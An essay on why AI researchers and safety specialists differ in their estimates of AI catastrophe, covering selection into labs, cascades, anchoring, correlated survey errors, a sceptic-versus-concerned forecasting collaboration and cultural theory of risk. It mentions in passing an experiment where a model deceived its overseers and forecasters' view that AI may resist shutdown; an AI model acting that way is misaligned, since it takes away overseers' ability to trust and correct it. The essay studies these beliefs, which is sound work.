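Some worried people went beyond taking safety jobs and started companies. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of emails released through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and in the company's own posts, includes a message that Sam Altman sent Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he added, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In November he proposed that the new lab's rules require its board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

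In April 2026, Musk testified in court about the same period. According to Fortune (2026), he traced OpenAI's origin to an argument with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, who he said had called him a "specieist". Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it's not OK to 'loot a charity'* reports that he also said he had had "extreme concerns about AI for a very long time", though lawyers at the trial disputed how much safety had mattered to him. The emails are better evidence than his testimony, because the founders wrote them long before the dispute, while Musk had an interest in how the jury saw OpenAI's original purpose.

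The founders may also have feared outcomes other than extinction. Musk wrote in 2016 that it would be very bad news if DeepMind, Google's AI lab, won with its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. That is partly a fear about who would control AI, which someone could hold while thinking AI was unlikely to kill everyone.

It is also unclear how far OpenAI's first employees shared the worry. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract talent. The announcement, OpenAI (2015), mentions the damage human-level AI could do to society if built or used incorrectly, but most of it is about benefits, open publication and the quality of the team. The company also competed on pay, raising the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 the day after the launch and asking the team to ignore other offers. Larger companies were still paying some researchers far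 more, so people who believed in OpenAI's mission were probably more likely to accept, which would have selected for idealism and only indirectly for fear.

OpenAI also received money because of concern about risk. Open Philanthropy (2017) thought that working closely with a leading AI developer was among the most effective ways it had to reduce the risk, and it named OpenAI and DeepMind as the two organisations that best fitted this plan. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*.

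Anthropic began with a further round of selection. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues to found Anthropic in 2021 as a company centred on safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had spent years funding research on existential risk, led its first large round of investment. When worried employees move from one lab to another, the average level of worry falls at the first and rises at the second, but stays the same across the industry. The level of worry at one lab is therefore a poor guide to the level at others. Anthropic has since hired many people who may have come for the pay or the research, so its founders' motives are not good evidence about its present staff either.

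### Worried people who stay away

Fear of AI can also keep people out of the labs. Someone who thinks a more powerful model might kill everyone may refuse to help build one, and several lab employees have resigned for this reason, some in 2026. Early in OpenAI's history, a correspondent unnamed in the published emails warned Musk that the lab's approach was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk. Someone with that opinion was unlikely to apply for a job there. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* names career choice as a reason AI researchers' estimates could be too low.

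Field's survey fits a mixture of the two kinds of selection. Respondents rated their agreement, on a five-point scale, with the statement that artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about. Safety researchers averaged 1.86, people in industry 2.93 and academics 3.18. We should see this wide gap between safety researchers and the other two groups if worry leads people into safety work but has little to do with whether they go into AI. However, the sample included very few safety researchers, so the result needs repeating with a larger group.

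The median estimate in ESPAI was 5% even among researchers who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines, and fear of such machines can't have drawn those people into the field. Selection can explain why safety specialists give 25% when other researchers give 5%, but it does much less to explain why the others give even 5%.

A different kind of selection might have contributed to that figure. People who expect AI to become very powerful have more reason to study it than people who think it will disappoint, and they can imagine such a technology doing great harm as well as great good. The field could then fill with enthusiasts who also put the chance of disaster at a few per cent, even if none of them joined because of the danger.

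### People who became alarmed late

Some of the best-known worried insiders had spent decades in AI before they became alarmed. Geoffrey Hinton began working on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI models, in the 1970s. For most of his career he thought that AI more intelligent than people was at least 30 to 50 years away. In May 2023 he said that he no longer believed this and had left Google to speak freely about the dangers. He later put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 30 years at 10% to 20%. He did not enter the field because he feared AI, so something he learned, or someone he listened to, must have changed his mind.

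Yoshua Bengio changed his mind at about the same time. He had advised OpenAI when it started, but has said he did not take the risk of losing control of AI seriously until 2023. He and Hinton signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that year.

Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. The three are a tiny sample, but one that was not selected for worry about AI, since the judges did not choose them for their opinions about extinction. Hinton and Bengio became alarmed, while LeCun has remained dismissive.

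Hinton's case shows that selection isn't the whole explanation, but not how often people change their minds as he did. A famous scientist who turns against his own invention makes news, while one who gradually stops worrying about AI probably doesn't, so journalists and conference organisers will find more people who have become alarmed, even if both changes are equally common. ESPAI's median did not change between 2016 and 2023, so it gives no sign of a large shift among published AI researchers in that period, although many people who became alarmed did so when the chatbots of 2023 appeared or later.

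### A selected group can still be right

In the example of the 1,000 graduates, we know how the safety teams came to have a mean estimate of 14%, but that doesn't tell us whether the risk is 20% or 1%, which depends on what AI systems will do. People who think a dam is cracked may be the first to volunteer to inspect it, and they may be right. Sceptics who dismiss safety specialists because they were worried from the start would also have to dismiss reactor engineers who started out calm.

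Selection reduces how much we can learn from the number of people who agree. If it is mostly worried people who apply to safety teams, those teams will be mostly worried whether or not AI is dangerous, so finding that 20 of the 29 members are worried is almost no evidence of danger. We learn more from the share of worried people among all 1,000 graduates, since nobody joined that group because of their views on AI risk. For the same reason, a 5% median from researchers who have thought little about the subject is in one way better evidence than 25% from a summit, though the people at the summit have thought about it far more.

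The selection of worried people into AI does not determine whether their arguments are sound. If a safety specialist shows that a method for controlling AI fails, the result holds regardless of why the specialist ran the test.

### Asking people before they choose

To measure selection, researchers would have to ask people to estimate the risk of catastrophe before they enter the field, and then follow them over time. They could start with all the first-year computer science students at several universities, including those with no interest in AI. Every year they would ask the same questions about risk and record who had gone into AI, joined a safety team or a frontier lab, resigned, or left for other work. They would need to keep questioning the people who left, because dropping them would introduce selection bias into the study itself.

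Suppose that after ten years the safety specialists gave a mean estimate of 14% and their former classmates gave 3%, a gap of 11 points. If the specialists had given 12% as students, when their classmates gave 3%, nine of the 11 points would have existed before anyone chose a career. The other two would have arisen later, for example from new knowledge or the influence of colleagues. If both groups had started at 3%, selection on prior worry would explain none of the gap.

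The study would have to be large, because few students become AI safety specialists. If one in 100 did, the study would need 10,000 students to include 100 future specialists. It might also have to start before university, as Sjöberg's work did, since some students will already have come across the arguments about AI and extinction at school or online.

A cheaper option would be for a lab to ask employees for their estimates of the risk of catastrophe on their first day, every year after that, and when they leave. This would show how worried people are when they arrive and whether the worried ones leave sooner. It would miss people who never applied because they were too frightened of AI or too unconcerned about it.

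## How worry could spread within research communities

People who join an AI safety team because they are worried may become more worried there, since most of their colleagues are worried too. Some of this would be ordinary learning, as colleagues show them new evidence or arguments. Some could be social contagion of belief, in which hearing what others think changes people's estimates without any new evidence or argument.

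Suppose two recruits each put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3%. Over lunch, a colleague tells one of them about an experiment in which a model deceived its overseers, and the recruit's estimate rises to 6%. The other hears only that everyone at the table says 20%, and goes up to 10%. Only the first recruit has heard any evidence. The second may still be acting sensibly, because colleagues who say 20% could have good evidence they didn't mention. But if those colleagues also got their number from other people at lunch, the team has become more alarmed without any new evidence.

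If much of the alarm among insiders spreads from colleague to colleague, people who know the same facts should give different risk estimates depending on whom they spend time with. Estimates should also rise after prominent colleagues say they are afraid.

### Cascades, anchors and the cost of dissent

In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how sensible people can follow one another into a mistake, which they called an informational cascade. In an AI version of their model, researchers decide one after another whether AI is dangerous. Each has a private piece of evidence that points to the right answer two times out of three, and can see what earlier researchers decided but not why. The first follows their own evidence. If the second makes the same decision, the third should copy them even if their own evidence points the other way, because two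 decisions outweigh one piece of evidence. Everyone later is in the same position, so only the first two researchers' evidence affects what the group decides.

If researchers toss a coin whenever the evidence is evenly balanced, a long line of them will settle on the wrong answer about 29% of the time. The line is hardly more reliable than one researcher deciding alone, who would be wrong 33% of the time. If 1,000 researchers decided separately and then voted, the majority would almost never be wrong.

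AI researchers don't fit this model very well, because they publish their reasons and give estimates such as 7%, which contain more information than a yes or a no. A cascade is more likely when people see only a decision, such as an admired scientist's resignation from a lab. A cascade can also collapse quickly, because it starts from very little evidence, so one strong public finding may be enough to reverse it.

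Published numbers can influence people too, through what psychologists call anchoring. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was above or below a supposedly random number, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who had seen the number 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65. For AI, 5% could be such an anchor. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom reported it as a survey estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, years before the first ESPAI survey, in 2016, also had a median of 5%.

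The briefing material for the 2022 tournament (XPT) listed seven earlier forecasts and survey results on AI risk. Four were 5%, and the others were 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. One participant, who had put the risk of extinction at 22%, suspected that many others saw 10% as the alarmist position and didn't want to go above it. Another recalled that about an eighth of his group had used a published model of the risk with their own numbers.

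Anchoring can't explain why the tournament's experts were more alarmed than its superforecasters, however. Both groups had the same list, which should have pulled their estimates together, yet the experts' median for a global AI catastrophe was almost six times as high. In a large online experiment, people who had predicted well before were just as susceptible to anchoring as everyone else, which counts against the idea that superforecasters resist it better. In a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, an employee guessed that the way a question was asked would affect experts less than the public, because most of the experts already had considered opinions. The organisers could have tested this by giving randomly chosen participants different lists.

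People may also hide their opinions because disagreeing could hurt their careers. A safety researcher who privately puts the risk at one in a thousand might worry that colleagues will think them naive, or that a grant-maker will question why they want funding. If such people stay quiet, newcomers hear mostly high estimates and take them for the general view. An anonymous survey makes it safer to disagree, but it can't undo the influence of what people heard before they answered.

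### How many independent opinions a survey contains

A survey of thousands of people seems trustworthy because individual mistakes should cancel out. Mistakes that people share do not. Suppose *n* people make estimates with the same variance, *s*², and the errors of any two people are correlated at *r*. The variance of their average is then *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. For *m* independent people it would be *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judgments:

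*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) had 2,778 respondents. If their errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.1, their answers would carry about as much information as those of 10 independent people. At a correlation of 0.01, the equivalent would be about 97 people. Both values are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the real correlation.

A larger survey would hardly help, because the effective number of independent estimates can never exceed 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.1, the 1,321 people who answered ESPAI's main question about extinction would count as about 10 independent estimates, as would all 2,778 respondents. If a typical researcher's estimate were wrong by 20 percentage points, the average of 2,778 independent estimates would typically be wrong by about 0.4 points, and the average of 10 would be wrong by about six.

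We can't estimate the correlation from the answers to a single question, because a shared error looks just like agreement. A high correlation wouldn't prove contagion either. Researchers who had never met could make the same mistake because they learned from the same textbooks, watched the same films or misread the same question. The shared error could also make everyone's estimate too low. Superforecasters may share errors too, since many of them use the same methods and may choose the same misleading base rates.

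### A close-knit community

Errors are probably more correlated among AI safety specialists than among published AI researchers, most of whom work on other topics and have little contact with one another. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues identified four channels through which the AI safety community develops and spreads its ideas: online community-building (including web forums and career advice), forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

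Someone could come across the idea of existential risk on a forum, get career advice from an organisation that takes it seriously, and then enter a prize competition whose judges also take it seriously. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, Ahmed and colleagues found close-knit networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation. They saw a risk of monoculture, in which everyone comes to think alike. The proposed code would require researchers to publish their materials and document their methods so that outsiders could check their claims.

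Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly argues that people worried about existential risk escaped academia's baggage by building their own intellectual institutions, but may also have lost some of its strengths, presumably including criticism from people with no stake in the community. Researchers who study AI's present harms could offer more of that criticism, but a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers found that safety and ethics researchers mostly work with others in their own field.

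Opinion within the community can be very uniform. According to *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, researchers on long-term AI questions at OpenAI, DeepMind and several safety organisations were surveyed in early 2021. Of those who answered, 91% gave at least a 10% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what people intended. That outcome is broader than extinction. Worry spreading between colleagues could produce such agreement, but we would also expect it if worried people had chosen these jobs or if the evidence really were strong.

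These studies show that worry could spread easily among safety specialists, but not that it has. Every scientific field has jargon, reputations and friendships. To measure the spread of worry, someone would have to record people's estimates before and after they joined a research community. The closest example is the before-and-after survey at Harvard in March 2026, in which newcomers' estimates rose by about 12 points on average while no self-described expert's rose. The newcomers had heard an hour of arguments and counterarguments, so much of that change may have been learning.

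The tournament provides some evidence against worry spreading quickly. The experts spent one stage in teams with other experts, which should have raised their estimates if worry spread quickly, but few participants changed their minds. However, many of the experts had already spent years among worried people and might have adopted their colleagues' opinions long before the tournament began.

Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI risk overestimated the long-range forecasts that others would give. We would expect this error from people who mostly talk to those who agree with them. However, people of all opinions tend to assume that others think as they do, so we can't tell from the error where the worried participants' own estimates came from.

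Survey results from 2023 count against the idea that worry spread widely among published AI researchers. In May of that year, Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others signed the Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction, and newspapers around the world reported it. Yet ESPAI's median for an "extremely bad" outcome was still 5% that October. Because so many people answer in round numbers, a small rise in worry might not have moved the median, but a large one should have. Researchers who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else, and they had presumably spent little time among people who talk about it.

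### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The project that followed the tournament tested whether the two sides would agree if they had more time and better opponents. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants worked for eight weeks in April and May 2023 (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*).

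The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The definition was narrower than "extinction or disempowerment" in ESPAI because it excluded permanent loss of control if people survived in large numbers.

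The sceptics began by reading essays on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The rest of the debate took place on an online forum, where moderators stepped in when it became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

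The estimates hardly moved:

| Probability of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned participants, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned participants, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics had little to do with even the small fall in the concerned participants' estimates. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

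The participants could explain each other's reasoning. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked both sides for the best arguments on each side, the sceptics' summary of the case for concern closely matched what the concerned participants wrote, and the reverse was also true. They disagreed mainly about four things:

- **When AI will far surpass people.** The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045. The median sceptic said 2450.
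- **What AI systems will want.** The concerned participants thought that many kinds of AI would seek resources and resist being shut down. The sceptics saw too little evidence that AI would want to harm large numbers of people.
- **How hard it is to kill everyone.** The sceptics stressed that some people would survive almost any attack. This was only part of the dispute, since the medians for an AI disaster that killed more than 60% of humanity were still 1% and 32%.
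- **How society will respond.** The sceptics expected people to notice the danger and control it. The concerned participants expected competition to make developers careless.

These disputes reflected different ideas about what counts as good evidence. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that many large animals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents.

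### What the failure to agree implies

A lack of information that the concerned group could easily have supplied can't explain most of the 20-point gap between them and the sceptics. The sceptics did most of the reading, could question specialists and could state the case for concern accurately, yet their median rose by only 0.02 percentage points. They may still have lacked some of what a safety specialist learns over several years, either because 80 hours was too short to absorb it or because it is hard to put into words.

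The result is also evidence against any theory that people become worried just by hearing worried people talk. Each side heard the other's estimates for two months, and neither adopted them. But the organisers had chosen people with firm, well-argued opinions, who should be the hardest to influence. A student at their first meeting about AI safety may be much easier to sway.

People might also adopt opinions only from those they already trust. The participants' forecasts fit this idea. Rosenberg and colleagues asked them how 33 possible developments by 2030 would change their estimates, then calculated which developments would be most informative, allowing for how likely each one was. For both sides, a change of mind among their own peers ranked highest.

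Sceptics and concerned participants both trusted people like themselves far more than they trusted the other group. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI would rise from 0.1% to 1% if the typical superforecaster came to put it at 5% or more. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic's would stay at 0.1%. The concerned participants were somewhat more willing to learn from superforecasters than the sceptics were to learn from alignment researchers.

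Both learning and contagion could produce this pattern. A sceptic might reason that superforecasters would change their minds only if something alarming had happened, and Rosenberg and colleagues think this explanation is more likely than simple deference. But people can still count the same evidence more than once. If five colleagues raise their estimates because of one experiment, someone who raises their own estimate after reading about the experiment, and then again for each colleague, has counted it six times.

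It is also not unusual for an adversarial collaboration to end without agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. The most common result was a deeper understanding of the problem rather than a clear winner. The sample included only people who had finished a project, so it probably makes the method look better than it is. Since scholars in other fields also remain divided after long and careful argument, the deadlock over AI is weak evidence that either side is under unusual social pressure.

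### Confidence can spread too

Calm researchers may also have taken their opinion from colleagues. In a 2023 New Scientist article, *Facing AI extinction*, an AI researcher recalled knowing the arguments about power-seeking AI before 2012 but assuming that other researchers had good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, the researcher decided that the main reasons were cultural and historical, and connected them with earlier waves of excitement about AI that had ended in disappointment. This is how an information cascade, in which each person takes everyone else's calm as evidence, would look to someone inside it. But this is one person's memory, written after they had become alarmed.

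*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* also blames the bystander effect, in which nobody wants to be the first to raise an alarm, so everyone looks calm and takes the others' calm as reassurance. It argues that AI researchers' public behaviour didn't match their answers to a 2022 survey, in which about half of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. One reader replied that many researchers have no settled probability for extinction. In this reader's view, they distrust abstract arguments and will give a number when surveyed, but they aren't hiding a private fear. If that reader is right, the survey figures overstate how alarmed researchers were, and there was little worry for social pressure to suppress.

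Nuclear engineers' confidence shows some of the same signs. They kept returning to one in a million, first as the level of safety that a committee wanted proved in 1950, then as an estimate in 1957 and again in 1973. The estimates covered somewhat different accidents, and nobody had enough operating experience to support them, so it would be surprising if independent judgments had kept producing the same number. The earlier figure may have influenced the later ones, although "one in a million" is also a common way of saying that something is very unlikely.

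The engineers could have shared an error without copying each other's opinions. If 100 of them assumed that the containment building would hold, asking all 100 was little better than asking one. When they realised in 1966 that it might fail, all their estimates became doubtful at once.

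## Cultural values and the technology enthusiast who fears AI

Colleagues usually share values as well as information, and their values may affect which dangers they take seriously. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued this in *Risk and Culture* (1982), which is largely about American disputes over pollution and nuclear power. According to their cultural theory of risk, people fear dangers that threaten their preferred way of organising society and play down those that would discredit it.

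For example, someone who thinks big companies have too much power has a motive to believe a chemical plant is poisoning the river, because the government would then have to restrict the plant. The plant's owner, who dislikes regulation, has a motive to doubt the same evidence. Both may be sincere. Douglas and Wildavsky saw such quarrels as part of an "ongoing debate about the ideal society".

### Group, grid and four outlooks

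*Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, by the legal scholar Dan Kahan, describes the theory's two dimensions, which Douglas called group and grid. Group is how much people depend on one another and act together. Grid is how far rank, sex, age or office determines what each person may do. An army is high in both because soldiers live and fight together under strict ranks, while a street market is low in both because anyone can set up a stall and the traders compete.

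The two dimensions give four outlooks:

| Outlook | Group | Grid | Expected view of a new technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualist | Low | Low | Welcomes it, and suspects that warnings are an excuse to restrict business |
| Hierarchical | High | High | Accepts it if the proper authorities do, and hears warnings as criticism of them |
| Egalitarian | High | Low | Distrusts it, especially if large companies profit while others bear the risk |
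| Fatalist | Low | High | Sees little point in precautions, because nobody can control what happens |

Wildavsky's doctoral student Karl Dake first tested the theory with survey data, which came from residents of San Francisco and Oakland. Dake built a separate scale for each outlook and later added one for fatalism. For instance, agreeing that private profit is the main motive for hard work counted towards individualism. Dake then compared people's scores with their concern about problems such as inflation, crime and nuclear energy.

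Kahan objected that the answers within each of Dake's scales often did not fit together well, and that one person could score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism, in which case the theory made no clear prediction about them. Kahan's team instead used two scales, one running from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian, so that everyone had a single position on the map. They dropped fatalism, which Kahan found hard to understand as a shared way of life, and put "hierarchical individualists" in its corner of the map. An example is a rancher who resents the government but expects ranch hands, wife and children to keep to their places.

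### The white men who worried least

Surveys since the 1990s have found that white men worry less than women and ethnic minorities about many dangers, including pollution and handguns. Differences in education don't explain this, and women see more risk than men even among scientists who assess risks for a living.

In *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007), Kahan, Braman and colleagues surveyed 1,800 Americans and traced the pattern to a minority of white men with hierarchical and individualist values. These men made up less than a sixth of the population, according to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, but dismissed environmental risks so strongly that they lowered the average risk rating for all white men. Once the researchers accounted for them, the differences between the sexes and between racial groups disappeared.

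Kahan and colleagues argued that people protect the identities that give them standing. In this outlook, men earn respect through authority in business and industry, so a claim that industry is dangerous threatens their status as well as their income. If many of the experts who rated nuclear power as safe were men with this outlook, their values may have contributed to that rating.

### Why AI researchers might be expected to stay calm

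AI researchers are mostly male, highly educated and favourable to technology, and they owe their status to AI. The theory therefore seems to predict that they will dismiss talk of catastrophe.

Kahan's work on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, makes AI insiders' alarm even more surprising. Americans who said they already knew a lot about nanotechnology saw little danger in it, and they were also less worried than other people about nuclear power, genetically modified food, guns and the internet. Their knowledge probably wasn't the reason. When Kahan's team gave a random part of the sample balanced information about nanotechnology, the share who thought its benefits outweighed its risks rose from 61% to 86% among hierarchical individualists but fell from 61% to 23% among egalitarian communitarians. Hierarchical individualists were also more likely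 to have already sought out information about nanotechnology. If AI attracted its early enthusiasts in the same way, its researchers should worry less than most people about risks.

However, well-educated men are not necessarily hierarchical and individualist. The closest available evidence on insiders' values comes from O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues' *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2022). In 2021 they gave versions of Kahan's scales to 3,524 US adults and to 425 students finishing an AI course in an online master's programme at Georgia Tech. Most of the students worked in computing, and 81% of those in the computer science programme were men.

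The students were about half a standard deviation less individualist than the public and about a quarter of a standard deviation more egalitarian. Fewer than half were white. Kahan's results would lead us to expect people with these values to worry more about pollution or nuclear waste. So the apparent contradiction between AI researchers' values and their alarm may come partly from a wrong guess about their values.

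The students are an imperfect stand-in for AI researchers, since only 12% worked directly in AI. They also supported using AI far more than the public did, by 1.17 points on a five-point scale. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues did not ask about catastrophe.

AI doesn't seem to divide the public as older technologies did, either. Egalitarians usually distrust new technologies, but in this survey the more egalitarian members of the public tended to support AI more. Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, found across five survey experiments that conservatives trusted AI less, partly because they saw more risk in it. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reports that AI is not a polarised issue among US adults. We therefore can't assume that a rule about values from the nuclear debate applies to AI.

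### Fear of losing human control

The theory can be reconciled with the alarm if AI threatens something individualists value. Unlike a power station, a very capable AI might make decisions for people, and those who prize self-reliance could find that worse than pollution. Elon Musk expressed a fear of this kind in 2016 when he complained about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of attitudes to regulation in several countries, cites psychological research in which loss of autonomy is one source of resistance to AI.

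Kahan's theory allows for this. The Cultural Cognition Project predicts that hierarchical and individualist white men will worry about private activities or regulations that threaten their identity, and it says its later survey data support this prediction.

The available evidence on AI suggests the opposite, though. Individualists in O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' survey were more supportive of AI. The questions were about uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, so an individualist might welcome them all and still fear a superintelligence. But the usual remedies for AI risk are government rules and international agreements, which individualists tend to dislike. The theory therefore implies that they have one motive to fear AI and another to deny the danger. It doesn't predict which is stronger, so it can't explain why an individualist is calm or frightened.

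### The safety community as a sect

Douglas and Wildavsky thought that small groups of morally committed equals, which they called sects, were especially prone to fear catastrophe. Members join by choice and can leave, and no leader has enough authority to hold them. A terrible danger, which they can blame on greedy or powerful outsiders, gives them a reason to stay together. Douglas and Wildavsky counted some environmental campaign groups as sects, including Friends of the Earth.

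AI safety specialists resemble a sect in some ways. Many belong to a close-knit community, chose their work for moral reasons, and fear an irreversible disaster that they blame on companies racing one another. But a sect in Douglas and Wildavsky's sense keeps its distance from business and government, whereas many safety specialists work for frontier labs, and some founded one. They also tend to expect great benefits from AI if developers can make it safe. A campaign group such as PauseAI may fit the description of a sect better than Anthropic's alignment team does.

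Researchers could test the comparison between safety specialists and sects by asking the specialists about older technologies. Sects should distrust most products of big industry, so the specialists should see more danger than other educated people do in nuclear power, pesticides and genetically modified food. If they fear AI but none of these, a general hostility to industry can't explain their fear. In the 2022 tournament, participants who were more worried about AI were also more worried about nuclear weapons and biological threats. This doesn't settle the question, because people of any outlook might fear weapons and epidemics.

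Even if the comparison holds for safety specialists, it may not hold for most published AI researchers, who have little contact with the safety community.

### Expecting great benefit and great danger

People can be enthusiastic about a technology without thinking it safe, so the enthusiast who fears AI may not be a puzzle. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) found that lay people who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit, with correlations of −0.50 in a Chinese sample of 60 people and −0.34 in a German one. But even the stronger correlation accounts for only a quarter of the variation, which leaves room for many people who see both high risk and high benefit.

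*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes, in reviewing earlier surveys, that AI researchers often give substantial probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. They could do so simply because they expect AI to become powerful. Suppose two researchers agree that superintelligent AI, if anyone builds it, has a 70% chance of bringing enormous benefits and a 10% chance of killing everyone. One puts the chance that anyone builds it this century at 10%, and the other puts it at 90%. The first therefore gives enormous benefits a 7% chance and extinction a 1% chance, while the second gives them 63% and 9%. The second researcher's probabilities are nine times as high for both outcomes, though the two may have identical values.

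This is the most convincing of the three answers because it fits AI researchers' survey responses without needing a special theory of what they value. Unlike the other two, it also predicts that among researchers who differ mainly in how capable they expect AI to become, those who expect the most benefit will also expect the most danger, the opposite of the pattern among lay people.

However, the example assumes a 10% chance of extinction if superintelligence arrives, without explaining why people would believe it. Supporters of nuclear power also expected great benefits, but they did not usually think it had a 10% chance of killing everyone. People with high expectations of a technology can be both enthusiastic and afraid, but they still need some reason to think it could escape control.

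### Sjöberg's objection

Sjöberg, who doubted Slovic's account of risk perception, thought cultural theory was wrong. In *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception*, Sjöberg (1998) reported that scales like Dake's explained only about 5% of the variation in perceived risk in later, mostly European studies, or 7% after correcting for the scales' unreliability.

To give the theory a fairer test, Sjöberg gave Dake's original American scales to 141 members of a church organisation in Fresno, California. The pattern of correlations closely matched Dake's. But on average, the scales explained only 9.3% of the variation in people's concern about 36 social problems and 3.4% of the variation in their ratings of 51 risks. The scales explained the most variation for poverty and racial injustice, which are political issues, and no more than average for technology.

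Explaining 5% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. If we split people in half by their values, and again by how much risk they saw, about 57% of the more egalitarian half would also be in the more worried half, compared with 43% of the less egalitarian half. A poll could detect a difference of that size, but it would be almost useless for predicting what any one person thinks. A correlation this weak would not produce much difference between insiders and the public either. A group that differed from the public by half a standard deviation in its values, as the Georgia Tech students did on individualism, would differ by only about a tenth of a standard deviation in perceived risk.

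Claire Marris and colleagues, whose British study also found low figures, thought the overall pattern of correlations still supported the theory. Sjöberg answered that weak correlations can easily come from other differences between people, such as sex or education. Kahan, who also defended the theory, blamed Dake's scales and reported that the newer ones explained Americans' views on several risks better than education, income or political ideology did. He also saw no reason to expect questions written for Americans to work in Sweden.

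Rival theories also explain individual differences poorly. In *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches*, Sjöberg calculated that Slovic's approach, based on qualities such as dread, explained only about 20% of the variation in perceived risk.

Values may matter more among people with strong political commitments. Sjöberg acknowledged one large exception, a study by Stanley Rothman and Robert Lichter of American elites, from military leaders to liberal journalists. Two measures of ideology explained more than 40% of the variation in how risky these elites thought nuclear power plants were. AI insiders, who include both campaigners for a pause and people who want to build faster, could be divided in the same way. But Sjöberg's church members also answered Rothman and Lichter's ideology questions, and their answers explained hardly any of the variation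 in their views on nuclear power. He suspected that the original study's risk questions were themselves close to political opinions.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' results for AI support the theory less than they first appear to. Their statistical model explained 26% of the variation in whether the public thought AI would benefit society, and only 11% when the researchers removed the effects of values. But those values included general risk aversion and scepticism about technology, as well as individualism and egalitarianism. One of the statements about technology was "I am worried about where all this technology is leading", and people who agree with that would naturally expect less benefit from AI.

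### Values that nobody has measured in AI insiders

Most recent research on values and AI has studied the public. *Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) linked Americans' concern about AI to their trust in science and to whether they preferred precaution or unrestricted innovation. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) examined how left-wing, right-wing, libertarian and authoritarian values shape British attitudes to AI. *Cultural values, risk characteristics, and risk perceptions of controversial issues* (2024) tested cultural theory on 629 people in France and found that the effects of values depended largely on the hazard. AI was not among the hazards it listed.

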